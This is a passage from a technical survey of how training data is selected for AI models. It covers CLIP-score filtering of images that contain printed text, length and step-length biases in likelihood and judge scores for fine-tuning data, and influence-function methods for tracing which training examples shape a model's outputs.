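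Yu and colleagues used each score to keep the same share of a pool, and the flipped score produced better models when that share was 40% or less, especially at 10% and 20%. Each result came from a single model, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Their full pipeline did well on the DataComp benchmark, but it combined the flipped score with several other steps.

T-MARS, the method of Maini and colleagues, masks the text before scoring:

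1. A detector finds the areas that contain text, without reading it.
2. The program fills each area with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. CLIP scores the masked image against the original caption.
4. The selector keeps the pairs with the highest masked scores, and the new model trains on the original, unmasked images.

In the sample of 500 pairs, this masking procedure kept 7% of the images in which only the text matched the caption, 48% of those in which both the text and the picture matched, and 67% of those with a matching picture and no text. An older rule, which removes any image whose text shares five consecutive characters with its caption, kept 8%, 22% and 99% of the same groups. Masking kept more of the images in which both matched, but it discarded a third of the text-free images because their captions fitted poorly.

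The cleanest comparison used a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, which had already been filtered by CLIP score. A ResNet-50 model trained on the whole pool reached 26.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Keeping only the half with the highest CLIP scores lowered accuracy slightly, to 25.7%, but masking the text in the images before scoring them and then keeping the top half raised it to 32.5%.

The next table shows results on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, where every model trains for the same number of steps.

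| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average on 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 million | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 38 million | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Shared-character rule | 34 million | 29.4% | 34.3% |
| T-MARS | 25 million | 33.0% | 36.1% |
| Full pipeline with flipped score | 23 million | 31.8% | 36.2% |

T-MARS kept fewer pairs than the CLIP filter, which may explain part of its lead. The two repairs are effectively tied on the 38-task average. Yu and colleagues trained at least ten models for each version of their pipeline, and the average varied with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

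Maini and colleagues also tested why removal helps by adding different types of artificial examples to a training set. Images in which only the printed text matched the caption lowered accuracy about as much as images with the wrong caption (−0.89 and −0.80 on the study's scale). Images with a matching picture raised accuracy by similar amounts whether they had matching text (+0.27), unrelated text (+0.24) or no text (+0.23). The test measured recognition of ten kinds of object and did not measure the ability to read text.

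### Filters in 2025 and 2026

The ordinary CLIP score is still in use. The developers of the image generator *Yuan-TecSwin* (2025) discarded pairs that scored below 0.20 with a multilingual version of CLIP. *DOSE* (2026) combines a language model's judgement of the text with a score from ViT-B/32, the same kind of model that LAION's developers used. CLIP scores are also still used to check other filters. *Trust the Model* (2025) uses a small vision-language model to choose pairs, and cites a rise in the average CLIP score from 0.298 to 0.313 as one sign of success. The average would also rise if a filter kept more images with printed captions.

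Text in images still affects CLIP models themselves. *Dyslexify* (2025) describes attacks that change a model's output by adding words to an image, and proposes a defence that finds and suppresses the components responsible, without further training. A model with this defence might also make a better filter.

Other recent filters learn what to keep instead of explicitly correcting for text. Shechter and Carmon (2025), in *Filter Like You Test*, combined 12 scores, none of which involves masking or mirroring text, and chose the weights for their effect on ImageNet performance. The two ordinary CLIP scores received weights of 0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.80 for the score from a CLIP model fine-tuned on cleaner data. Keeping the top 20% of examples by combined score gave 35.9% accuracy on ImageNet in the DataComp benchmark, and repeating the best examples raised this to 40.1%. The procedure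 could have learned to discount printed captions, since reading them does not help on ImageNet. The weights alone do not show that it did, because the 12 scores overlap and could differ in usefulness for many other reasons.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, replaced CLIP with a small multimodal language model called UniFilter. They trained it on captions that another language model had written at four levels of quality, from unrelated to detailed and accurate. A caption that only repeats a title should not reach the top level. Models trained on the data UniFilter selected averaged 31.3% on five question-answering tests, compared with 28.7% for a strong CLIP-based filter. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, the figures were 32.5% and 30.7%. Although UniFilter had the best average, an older filter that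 grades how well a caption is written scored higher on TextVQA, at 35.2%.

### The case for keeping some printed text

Whether a printed caption is a spurious proxy depends on what the trained model is for. A model that sorts animal photographs gains little from being able to read text in images, but an assistant that answers questions about receipts, signs or charts must be able to read it. Brand names and slogans are also part of the meaning of many images.

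Lin and colleagues measured this trade-off with BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images. Pre-trained on 3 million random image-text pairs, BLIP scored 15.4% on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images. It scored 19.1% when every training image contained text and 13.7% when none did. On VQAv2, a test about ordinary photographs, it scored 71.1% with random pairs, 68.9% when every training image contained text, and 71.2% when none did. TextVQA accuracy peaked at 21.1% when BLIP was trained on images whose CLIP scores fell by at least 0.2 after their text was removed. Raising that threshold to 0.3 lowered accuracy to 18.4%.

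A filter can also accidentally remove images that a model needs to learn a skill. Yu and colleagues noticed that models trained on CLIP-filtered data were poor at recognizing digits, and suspected that the filters had removed a significant share of the images containing digits. Adding 1.6 million such images raised digit recognition from 12.2% to 30.4%, but lowered the ImageNet score by 1.1 points. They concluded that developers should look for a better balance instead of simply removing images with text.

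Text in images may do less harm when a model is trained without captions, because printed words then cannot serve as a shortcut for matching an image to its caption. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that a higher share of images containing text especially helped models trained this way read text and charts.

Several recent developers handle text in images separately from the main filter. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (2025) describes using CLIP to remove irrelevant pairs, then teaching reading with artificial images of text on natural scenes and web pages. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes filters for mismatched captions followed by a separate stage for rendering text, and the *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes adding posters, banners and logos as well as artificial text. Supplying these images separately lets developers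 choose how much text a model sees instead of letting a similarity score determine the amount.

Keeping only the clearest natural examples of images containing text may leave very few. The filter in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) keeps images with almost no text or with large, legible text, and rejects those in between. Of the 35.9 million images that passed this step, only 4,017 had large, legible text.

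## Likelihood, length and judged quality in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for developers to run a large language model over every answer to calculate its likelihood or grade its quality. Length can affect both scores, and some developers select directly by length. Length is harder to call spurious than captions printed in images, because a longer answer may contain more for a model to learn.

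### Average log-probability

A language model reads an answer token by token and gives each token a probability, based on the question and everything before that token. For a question q and an answer with T tokens, o_1 to o_T, the average log-probability is

s = (1/T) Σ log P(o_t | q, o_1, …, o_(t−1)).

The score is at most zero, and a score near zero means that the model could easily predict the answer. Developers usually compute it with the model they are about to train, on the theory that a model learns best from answers similar to what it would write itself. In one common use, stronger models write several worked solutions to each mathematics problem, and the selector uses the score to choose which ones a smaller model will learn from.

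Dividing by T keeps long solutions from scoring worse just because they contain more tokens, but the score still depends on how a solution divides into steps. The first token of a step is hard to predict because the solution could continue a calculation, check a result or change approach. Later tokens are usually much easier to predict, and a long step has more of them, so its first token lowers the average less. Wang and colleagues call the resulting preference for long steps "step length confounding".

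Suppose the first token of every step has a log-probability of −6 and every other token has −0.3. A step of n tokens then has an average log-probability of −0.3 − 5.7/n, which is −1.01 for 8 tokens and −0.40 for 60. The longer step scores much higher, though its reasoning may be no better.

Two real steps from the same study follow this pattern. Both open with "But again", and both have a very improbable first token. The 8-token step averages −2.15, while the 67-token step averages −0.41.

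### Which solutions the likelihood scores favoured

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 800 mathematics problems. Four reasoning models each wrote five solutions to every problem, and each selector kept five of the 20. The probabilities came from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The researchers had already removed solutions with wrong final answers, except on a few of the hardest problems, so the selectors mostly chose among correct solutions.

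They tried four scores:

- average log-probability;
- perplexity, which equals e^(−s);
- a local score, which averages each step separately and shows the model only the question and the four preceding steps;
- entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token.

With all four, the selected solutions had longer steps than the rejected ones, whose steps averaged about 30 tokens. Perplexity adds no independent evidence, because it ranks solutions exactly as average log-probability does. The preference for longer steps also appeared in a second dataset, with two other scoring models, and under three ways of dividing solutions into steps.

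The selected and rejected solutions differed in source as well as step length. One of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, wrote longer steps than the others, and its solutions had much higher average log-probabilities, so the likelihood selectors chose too many of them. Any harm to the trained model could come from the long steps, the weaknesses of this source, or the loss of variety. Comparing long-step and short-step solutions from the same source would help separate these causes.

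### Two corrections and their limits

The simpler correction leaves the first token of each step out of the average. The other uses regression. Let Z be the share of a solution's tokens that begin a step, f the average log-probability of those tokens, and d the average for the rest. Then

s = Zf + (1 − Z)d.

If f and d stay fixed, a small increase in Z changes s by (f − d) times that increase. First tokens are less probable than the others, so f − d is negative and solutions with many short steps score lower. Wang and colleagues approximate this relation with a linear equation, s ≈ β₁f + β₂d + γZ, and rank solutions by s − γZ.

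The estimate of γ across all the solutions was −0.68. An increase of 0.05 in the share of first tokens therefore has the same effect on the score as making every token 3.3% less probable. The estimate was also negative for each of the four source models separately, from −0.23 to −1.28, so the effect is not just a difference between sources.

A correction of this size could leave much of the bias in place. In the example with log-probabilities of −6 and −0.3, γ would have to be −5.7 to make the two steps equal. Using −0.68 moves the 8-token step only from −1.01 to −0.93, and the 60-token step from −0.40 to −0.38. First tokens are probably less extreme on average than in this example, so the smaller correction would remove a larger share of the bias.

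Dropping first tokens can also be an incomplete correction, because the second token of a step may be improbable too. In the shorter "But again" step, the second token had a log-probability of −4.38. Without their first tokens, the two steps have average log-probabilities of about −1.51 and −0.33, so roughly two thirds of the gap remains. Still, both corrections greatly reduced the difference in step length between selected and rejected solutions.

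### What the correction did for trained models

The researchers fine-tuned four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on the selected solutions. Dropping first tokens raised the average benchmark result by 6.28 points over the local score, the strongest earlier method they tested, and the regression correction raised it by 9.08. The regression's gain was about 12 points with the 800-problem dataset and 6 with a larger one. Most of the averages printed for the larger dataset are lower than the individual results beside them imply, and recalculating them raises the regression's overall gain to about 10.7 points.

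The table compares the selectors with simpler choices for Qwen3-4B-Base. Each row is based on about 4,000 solutions to the same 800 problems. MATH500 has 500 problems, and AIME 2025, which is harder, has only 30.

| Solutions used for training | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average log-probability | 15.8% | 59.4% |
| Highest local score | 20.8% | 71.6% |
| Random draw | 24.2% | 73.2% |
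| Shortest solutions | 20.8% | 71.2% |
| Longest solutions | 26.7% | 77.8% |
| Lowest regression-corrected score | 28.3% | 77.4% |
| Highest regression-corrected score | 30.8% | 80.0% |

Selecting by average log-probability was much worse than selecting at random, and correcting the score for step length reversed that result. We would expect this pattern if relying on a surface feature did harm. The likelihood selectors also chose shorter solutions overall, which may explain some of the loss but is unlikely to explain all of it, since training on the shortest solutions gave 71.2% on MATH500.

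Even the solutions with the lowest corrected scores produced better models than those with the highest local scores in all 16 comparisons (four models on four mathematics tests). Choosing the highest corrected scores instead of the lowest added only about 3.5 points on average. Most of the improvement over the local score therefore seems to come from removing its bias, and a smaller part from choosing solutions to which the model assigns high probability.

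In the table, even selecting the lowest corrected scores beats the random draw, which is odd if the corrected score measures usefulness. The random draw may have covered the 800 problems less evenly, or the difference may be partly noise.

### Selecting the longest answers

Selecting the longest examples had already worked well for chatbot data. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. They compared it with models trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 had graded highest and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that researchers had compiled by hand from online forums and their own writing.

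GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 1,030 new questions. The model trained on the longest answers beat the LIMA model in 46.3% of comparisons, lost in 28.3% and tied in the rest. It also beat the model trained on GPT-3.5's choices. The two Alpaca selections shared very few examples, and GPT-3.5 had given most of the longest answers a middling 3.5 out of 5, so a selector based on GPT-3.5's grades was not simply choosing long answers.

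Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, independently found much the same in three datasets, this time with a random baseline. The study's score is 1 + (wins − losses)/comparisons, so a score of 1 means the two models are tied.

| Dataset and number selected | Longest answers vs random draw | Longest answers vs highest ChatGPT grades |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
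| Dolly, 1,000 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | 1.14 | 1.06 |

Models trained on the shortest answers lost heavily to models trained on the full datasets, with scores between 0.15 and 0.21.

Selecting the longest answers did not always give the best results. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the longest answers from Evol-Instruct, another name for the WizardLM data, gave a win rate of 4.09% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 4.32% for the highest-graded ones. With the larger Llama-2-13B, fine-tuning on LIMA gave 5.64%, against 4.80% for the longest Alpaca answers. The researchers suggest that length has less of an advantage in Evol-Instruct because its examples are better to begin with, so a grader can find good ones more easily.

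### Checks against a biased judge

Most of these comparisons used GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 could be biased toward long answers, as the selector is. Zhao and colleagues checked for this bias in several ways.

A second judge, Google's PaLM-2, also preferred the longest-answer model, although it could share GPT-4's bias. Comparing models that write answers of similar length is a stronger check. The LIMA model's answers were about as long as those of the model that beat it. The researchers also asked a Mistral model trained on all of Alpaca to write more paragraphs. Its answers then averaged 197 tokens, but it still lost to the longest-answer model, whose answers averaged 184.

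In another check, the researchers raised the limit on output length for their best Llama-2-7B model, which they had trained on a polished version of the long answers. Its answers became 38% longer, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 7.88% to 7.83%. Extra length did not help this model, but its answers were already long, so the result does not rule out a judge preferring medium-length answers to short ones.

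The best direct evidence is a human evaluation in which the longest-answer model won 71.0% of 425 preferences on answers to 100 questions. Its opponent was the model trained on all of Alpaca, so the test does not show that length selects better data than GPT-3.5's grades or careful manual selection. That opponent also usually writes short answers, and although the researchers told evaluators to ignore length, people may find this difficult when the difference is large.

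Shen read 50 of the verdicts in which GPT-4 had picked the longest-answer model. In 33 of them, both answers met the request about equally well and the winner was more detailed, and Shen agreed that the detail made it more helpful. In four, GPT-4 chose a worse answer because it was more detailed. Shen also told GPT-4 to disregard length, and 94.17% of its verdicts stayed the same. That figure is hard to interpret because a judge strongly biased toward length might not follow the instruction.

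### Results from tests without a judge

Benchmarks with fixed answers can be scored without a judge. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the longest 5% of several datasets and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks, including tests of arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming.

| Dataset | All examples | Longest 5% | DEITA's 5% | Highest IFD, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 47.4 | 57.8 | 53.5 | 55.2 |
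| Alpaca-GPT4 | 53.6 | 60.0 | 57.4 | 60.5 |
| WizardLM | 56.6 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 59.8 |

A judge's preference for long answers cannot explain these results. The longest answers did better than those chosen by DEITA's learned quality score, and about as well as, or better than, those with the highest IFD difficulty scores. But the table does not include a random 5% sample, so part of the large gain over the full datasets could come from training on fewer poor examples. Shen included random selections and found a much smaller advantage for length. On seven benchmarks that do not require long answers, a model trained on 1,000 or more of the longest Alpaca answers averaged 49.9, compared with 47.9 for a random selection, 48.1 for the highest-graded answers and 47.4 for the model before fine-tuning.

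Choosing the longest answers did poorly, however, on IFEval, which uses a program to score exact compliance with instructions. Yang and colleagues selected 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 examples from either Alpaca or WizardLM to fine-tune Llama-2-13B. On the strictest measure, choosing the longest answers gave the worst result of any selector in five of these six settings and the second worst in the other. Its success rates were between 19.4% and 27.5%, compared with about 36% for training on either full dataset.

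The same study suggests that AlpacaEval scores are still biased toward longer answers. Training on the 5,000 WizardLM examples with the longest answers gave a win rate of 5.86%, against 4.91% for the same number chosen by a selector that avoids similar examples. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the order reversed, with 7.04% for the longest answers and 9.55% for the other selector. So some of the apparent advantage of choosing the longest answers came from the length of the trained model's own answers.

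Selecting examples by answer length also changes the mix of tasks. Shen found that "write", "generate", "create" and "compose" were the main verbs in 70% of the instructions with the longest Alpaca answers. These are mostly requests for compositions, which may be useful training for a chatbot but offer little practice in short, exact tasks. Comparing them with a random sample that has the same mix of verbs would show how much of the benefit comes from the tasks rather than the length of the answers.

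### Does a longer answer contain more information?

The argument for length as a useful proxy is that long answers give a model more to learn. Zhao and colleagues found that training loss fell more slowly on the longest answers than on random or short ones, and took this as a sign that the idea is right. Yang and colleagues interpret the 0.92 correlation mentioned earlier, between the length of Alpaca texts and their number of active autoencoder features, as support for it too.

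However, the correlation could arise from length alone. An autoencoder processes a text token by token, so each additional token is another chance to activate a new feature. If feature j has a probability p_j of being active at any one token, and the tokens are independent, a text of n tokens activates an average of

Σ_j [1 − (1 − p_j)^n]

different features. This total rises with n whatever the text says. With 1,000 features that each have a 1% chance per token, the expected number is 96 for 10 tokens, 395 for 50 and 866 for 200. Words drawn at random would produce the same kind of correlation, with nothing for a model to learn except which words are common.

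Real text is less random, and the feature count has some value for separating new material from pure repetition, since repeating a paragraph word for word would add few new features. But a useful explanation and an irrelevant digression both introduce new concepts, so the count cannot distinguish between them.

Researchers could test the information argument by training some models on answers with many features and others on answers of the same length with few, then comparing the models' performance. In Alpaca, length and feature count have a correlation of 0.92, so length accounts for about 85% of the variation in feature count. This leaves limited room for the comparison. The good results of the selectors that Yang and colleagues built from autoencoder features do not settle the question either. Those selectors examine the examples with the longest instructions first, and that order could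 have contributed to the results along with the variety of features.

Length seems most defensible as a proxy for quality within a single dataset where short answers often lack substance. It is less reliable across datasets. LIMA's training answers were more than twice as long as the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers, yet GPT-4 preferred the Llama-2-7B model trained on those Alpaca answers. The proxy would also fail if developers padded their answers, since the extra words would raise an answer's rank without making it more useful.

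### Judges now favour formatting more consistently than length

Unlike a word count, a model judge's grade can reflect an answer's content, but it may also depend on presentation. Early results suggested that model judges generally prefer long answers. Shen cites a 2023 test in which ChatGPT and Claude wrongly favored padded, repetitive answers more than 90% of the time and GPT-4 did so 8% of the time. Newer controlled tests find large differences between judges.

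Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had five models judge pairs of answers with the same content. In one group, one answer used Markdown and the other used plain prose. In another group of 50 pairs, one answer was an elaborated version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one.

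| Judge | Preference for Markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. To check this, two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. The four judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, while GPT-4o chose it in 53%, close to the human rate. The human sample is small, but the gap between the human rate and that of most judges is large.

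The preference for length is clear in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, and it is smaller when many pairs are judged ties. The negative score for Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore weak evidence that it prefers short answers, but better evidence that it lacks the strong preference for length found in some other judges.

Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version in each pair really was better. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Preferring the longer answer in these pairs is not a bias, so a test for length bias needs both padding and real omissions.

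### Grades for single answers

Soumik's judges compared two answers side by side, but a selector usually grades each answer on its own. The results can differ because a judge given only one answer has no shorter or plainer version to compare it with.

In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade single answers from 1 to 10. Most gave verbose versions slightly lower grades than the originals. GPT-4o's average, for example, fell from 9.12 to 8.78. Factual errors had a much larger effect, lowering GPT-4o's average to 4.00 and GPT-5.1's from 9.20 to 3.38.

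These results are some evidence against a general preference for long answers, but the test could not easily have revealed one. The researchers had chosen the 50 original answers because GPT-4o graded them highest, typically at 9 or 10, so an edit could lower a grade much more easily than raise it.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, avoided this problem with a strict grading prompt that kept average grades between 5 and 6. They edited answers to 4,500 questions and checked with human raters that the edits preserved quality. Adding a few explanatory or transitional phrases raised the grades Llama-3.1-8B gave by only 0.16 points on average. The gains ranged from 0.04 to 0.32 across nine benchmarks, and the smallest were within the margin of error. A second set of verbosity edits, designed to lower grades, lowered them by 0.60 on average.

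An unsupported claim of quality had a greater effect than the added phrases. When the researchers left the answer unchanged and appended a statement that it had been carefully revised, Llama-3.1-8B's grades rose by an average of 0.78 points. The model was clearly relying on a surface feature, since the statement adds nothing to the answer.

The effect on selection depends on how widely grades vary. Suppose grades follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, about the spread in this experiment, and the developer keeps the top 10%. Raising a typical group's grades by 0.16 points would let about 12% of that group pass the original cutoff. Raising them by 0.78 would let 22% pass, so a modest bias in the average grade can more than double a group's chance of selection. Real grades are often whole numbers, so the effect also depends on where the cutoff falls and how the selector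 breaks ties.

All seven judges that Xu and colleagues tested lowered their scores more for unfavourable cues than they raised them for favourable ones. GPT-4.1's scores changed by an average of −0.36 with unfavourable cues and +0.02 with favourable ones. A selector built on such a judge may do more harm by rejecting good answers with unfavourable cues than by admitting poor answers with favourable ones. An audit that only adds favourable cues would miss most of this problem.

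### Training on answers that judges rate highly

High grades do not guarantee that an answer is good training data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either 50 original answers or 50 altered ones that had also received high grades during preparation. The alterations included verbosity, needless elaboration and irrelevant references, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length.

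GPT-4o gave the model trained on the original answers an average score of 8.86 on new questions, compared with 8.46 for the model trained on altered answers and 8.06 for the model before fine-tuning. JudgeLM, a smaller model trained specifically to grade answers, scored the model trained on altered answers slightly higher than the one trained on the originals, at 8.57 to 8.51. With only ten training examples, that gap was larger, at 8.70 to 8.41. The choice of evaluator could therefore change which training set looks better.

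JudgeLM did not always favour the model trained on altered answers, however. On difficult science questions, under a minimal grading prompt, it gave that model 3.56 and the model trained on original answers 4.09. When the researchers diluted each set of 50 with 1,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, GPT-4o graded the two models almost equally, at 8.74 for original answers and 8.79 for altered ones. A few high-graded answers with surface defects may do little harm in a larger dataset, but a strict selector can make them a much larger share of the training set.

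Changing the grading prompt removes only part of the bias. When Soumik asked judges to reason step by step before choosing, the preference for Markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the strategies tested reduced the preference for length in every model. Developers can prevent judges from rewarding Markdown by removing it before grading and restoring it in the examples they keep. Length is harder to remove without losing content, so ranking answers within groups of similar length is safer, provided the developer wants a mix of short and long answers.

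## Influence and gradient scores

Influence scores have a clearer target than quality grades because they estimate how one example affects the trained model. Measuring that effect directly would take a full training run for every example, so developers estimate it from gradients. A text's gradient depends on its words and length as well as its meaning, so surface features can still affect which examples rank highest.

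### The influence formula

The gradient of a text is a list of numbers showing how the model's loss on that text would change with each weight. Let g_z be the gradient of a training example z, and g_q the gradient of a query q, the text whose prediction the developer wants to trace or improve. The influence score is

I(z, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

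To derive the formula, suppose the model's weights θ minimize the average loss on n examples, and the weight on example z then increases by a small amount ε. The gradient is still zero at the new minimum, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives H·(dθ/dε) + g_z = 0, so the model's weights move at the rate −H⁻¹g_z. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, which shifts the model's weights by about H⁻¹g_z/n and changes the loss on the query by about I(z, q)/n. Removing an example with a positive score would therefore make the query harder to predict.

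The estimate is very good for simple models. Suppose the model is the average of 100 numbers, with half the squared distance as the loss. Removing a number d above the average lowers the average by d/99, and the formula predicts d/100.

Language models fit the assumptions much less well. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train them to a true minimum and that the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, with 6.4 × 10^19 entries for a model with 8 billion weights, so practical methods replace it with something simpler. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) present one such method, TrackStar, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*.

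| Method | Replacement for the Hessian | Rescales gradients to equal length? |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | None; it adds up g_q·g_z over several stages of training | No |
| TRAK | Average products of training gradients, after random compression | No |
| TrackStar | Like TRAK's, but with query gradients mixed in and a correction from the optimizer | Yes |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer | Varies between studies |

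The replacement can reduce the effect of features that many examples share. Averaging the products ggᵀ gives large values in directions where many gradients are large, and the influence score divides by those values. Suppose a query's gradient has size 3 in a direction that reflects its question template and 1 in a direction that reflects the fact it is about. One training example shares only the template, with gradient (3, 0), and another shares only the fact, with gradient (0, 1). Without the Hessian, they score 9 and 1. If H has the values 9 and 0.1 in the two directions, they score 1 and 10.

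Gradient-based scores did poorly in early tests on fine-tuned language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chatbots on 20 harmful and 230 harmless examples, then tried to trace the chatbots' harmful answers to the training examples behind them. Three gradient-based scores ranked a harmful example first in at most 21% of cases, while a simple comparison of the model's internal representations did so in at least 96%. The researchers attribute the poor results to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the loose connection between changes in weights and changes in behaviour.

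However, a method that matches surface features could also do well on their test, because one small model wrote all the harmful answers and the harmless examples came from Alpaca. In the paper's illustration, the query and the example that the representation method retrieved both begin with "Give step-by-step instructions".

### Shared words and gradient size

Shared words raise an influence score because of how a network computes its gradients. For one token and one linear layer, the gradient is the product aδᵀ, where a is the layer's input and δ is the error that training passes back to its output. If the Hessian is left out, two tokens from different texts therefore add

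(a_q·a_z)(δ_q·δ_z)

to the score, and the total is a sum over all pairs of tokens. Texts with a word in common tend to have similar inputs at that word. When both texts also continue with the same next word, their errors are similar too.

At the output, the error is the model's list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the word that actually came next. If two texts have the same next word and the model gave it a probability of 0.1 in each, the dot product of their errors is about 0.81. If the next words differ and the model gave each a low probability in the other text, the dot product is close to zero. Sindlinger and colleagues excluded the output layer from their scores, but the errors in earlier layers still derive from the errors at the output.

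This dependence on words is partly legitimate. A model learns when to write "Paris" from a sentence that contains "Paris", whether or not the sentence mentions France. An audit has to test whether the score gives shared words more weight than they have in training.

Gradient size causes a separate problem, because a text's gradient is a sum over its tokens. Suppose each relevant token adds 1 in the query's direction, and each irrelevant token adds 1 in its own orthogonal direction. A text with n tokens, k of them relevant, then has a raw score of k and a gradient of length √(k² + n − k). Rescaling every gradient to length 1 changes the score to k/√(k² + n − k).

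| Text | Raw score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, 1 relevant | 1 | 0.50 |
| 25 tokens, 2 relevant | 2 | 0.38 |
| 400 tokens, 5 relevant | 5 | 0.24 |

The raw score favours the longest text, while the rescaled score favours the shortest, a fragment that may contain only a name. Neither ranks the 25-token sentence first, although it is long enough to state a complete fact.

Rescaling gradients nevertheless worked much better than leaving them unchanged in experiments by Chang and colleagues. They searched for the sources of facts in the 365 million passages of C4, the web crawl used to train their 8-billion-parameter model. Without rescaling, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages, and the top ten results included a passage stating the fact for only 1.5% of facts. Rescaling raised that share to 39.3%, and the full TrackStar method reached 51.5%.

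Rescaling does not remove every long passage, because a text that repeats a relevant word many times still has most of its gradient in the query's direction. For example, when the model wrongly answered "English" to a question about the language of "Présent", one of the top three passages was a website notice, repeated many times, that an entry was available only in English and a few other languages.

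### TrackStar and word matching

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the query words they contain, giving more weight to rare words. It uses no information about the model, so it is a natural trivial selector to compare with influence scores. Chang and colleagues compared it with TrackStar on 5,415 facts. They checked whether the top ten passages stated the fact, then measured how much the probability of the answer rose when they trained the finished model for one step on each passage.

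| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

TrackStar was worse than word matching at finding passages that state a fact, but better at finding passages that change the model's answer. In a smaller collection of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability by 0.90 points, while even sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52 points.

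The one-step test favours gradient scores, however. One step of ordinary gradient descent on example z lowers the query's loss by approximately the learning rate times g_q·g_z, so the test measures something close to the score. The test also starts from a fully trained model, which may have little left to learn from a plain statement of a well-known fact. Retraining without the passages would be a more independent test, but it would take too much compute for a model of this size.

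TRAK did badly in the same comparison. Chang and colleagues measured a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result) of 0.401 when each search covered only about 300 distractors, but 0.001 when it covered all 19.6 million sentences. A score that is accurate on a small set of candidates can therefore fail on a realistic pool.

Gradient scores and word matching also disagree on other tasks. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 scores on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The scores used gradients, internal states, text embeddings or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately between scores that used the same kind of information and little between scores that used different kinds, and agreement varied by task. Artefacts of the prompt format and shared words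 explained part of the agreement between different kinds of score, so agreement between two scores is weak evidence that both are right.

### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the most direct test of what influence scores retrieve. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every training sentence their filter identified as having it. They trained one model on the full data and another, with the same starting weights, on the filtered data. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the first had probably learned those from the removed sentences. Finally, they scored a sample of about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

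The models were versions of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the score was the difference

ΔI(z) = I(z, correct sentence) − I(z, incorrect sentence).

Subtracting cancels much of the influence that comes from words the two sentences share. The table gives, for the largest model, the average share of the top ten sentences that had the property. GradSim is a simple version of TracIn that uses only the finished model and rescales the gradients.

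| Property | Test items | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Words that need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore") | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Below K-FAC |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Below K-FAC |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | About equal to K-FAC |

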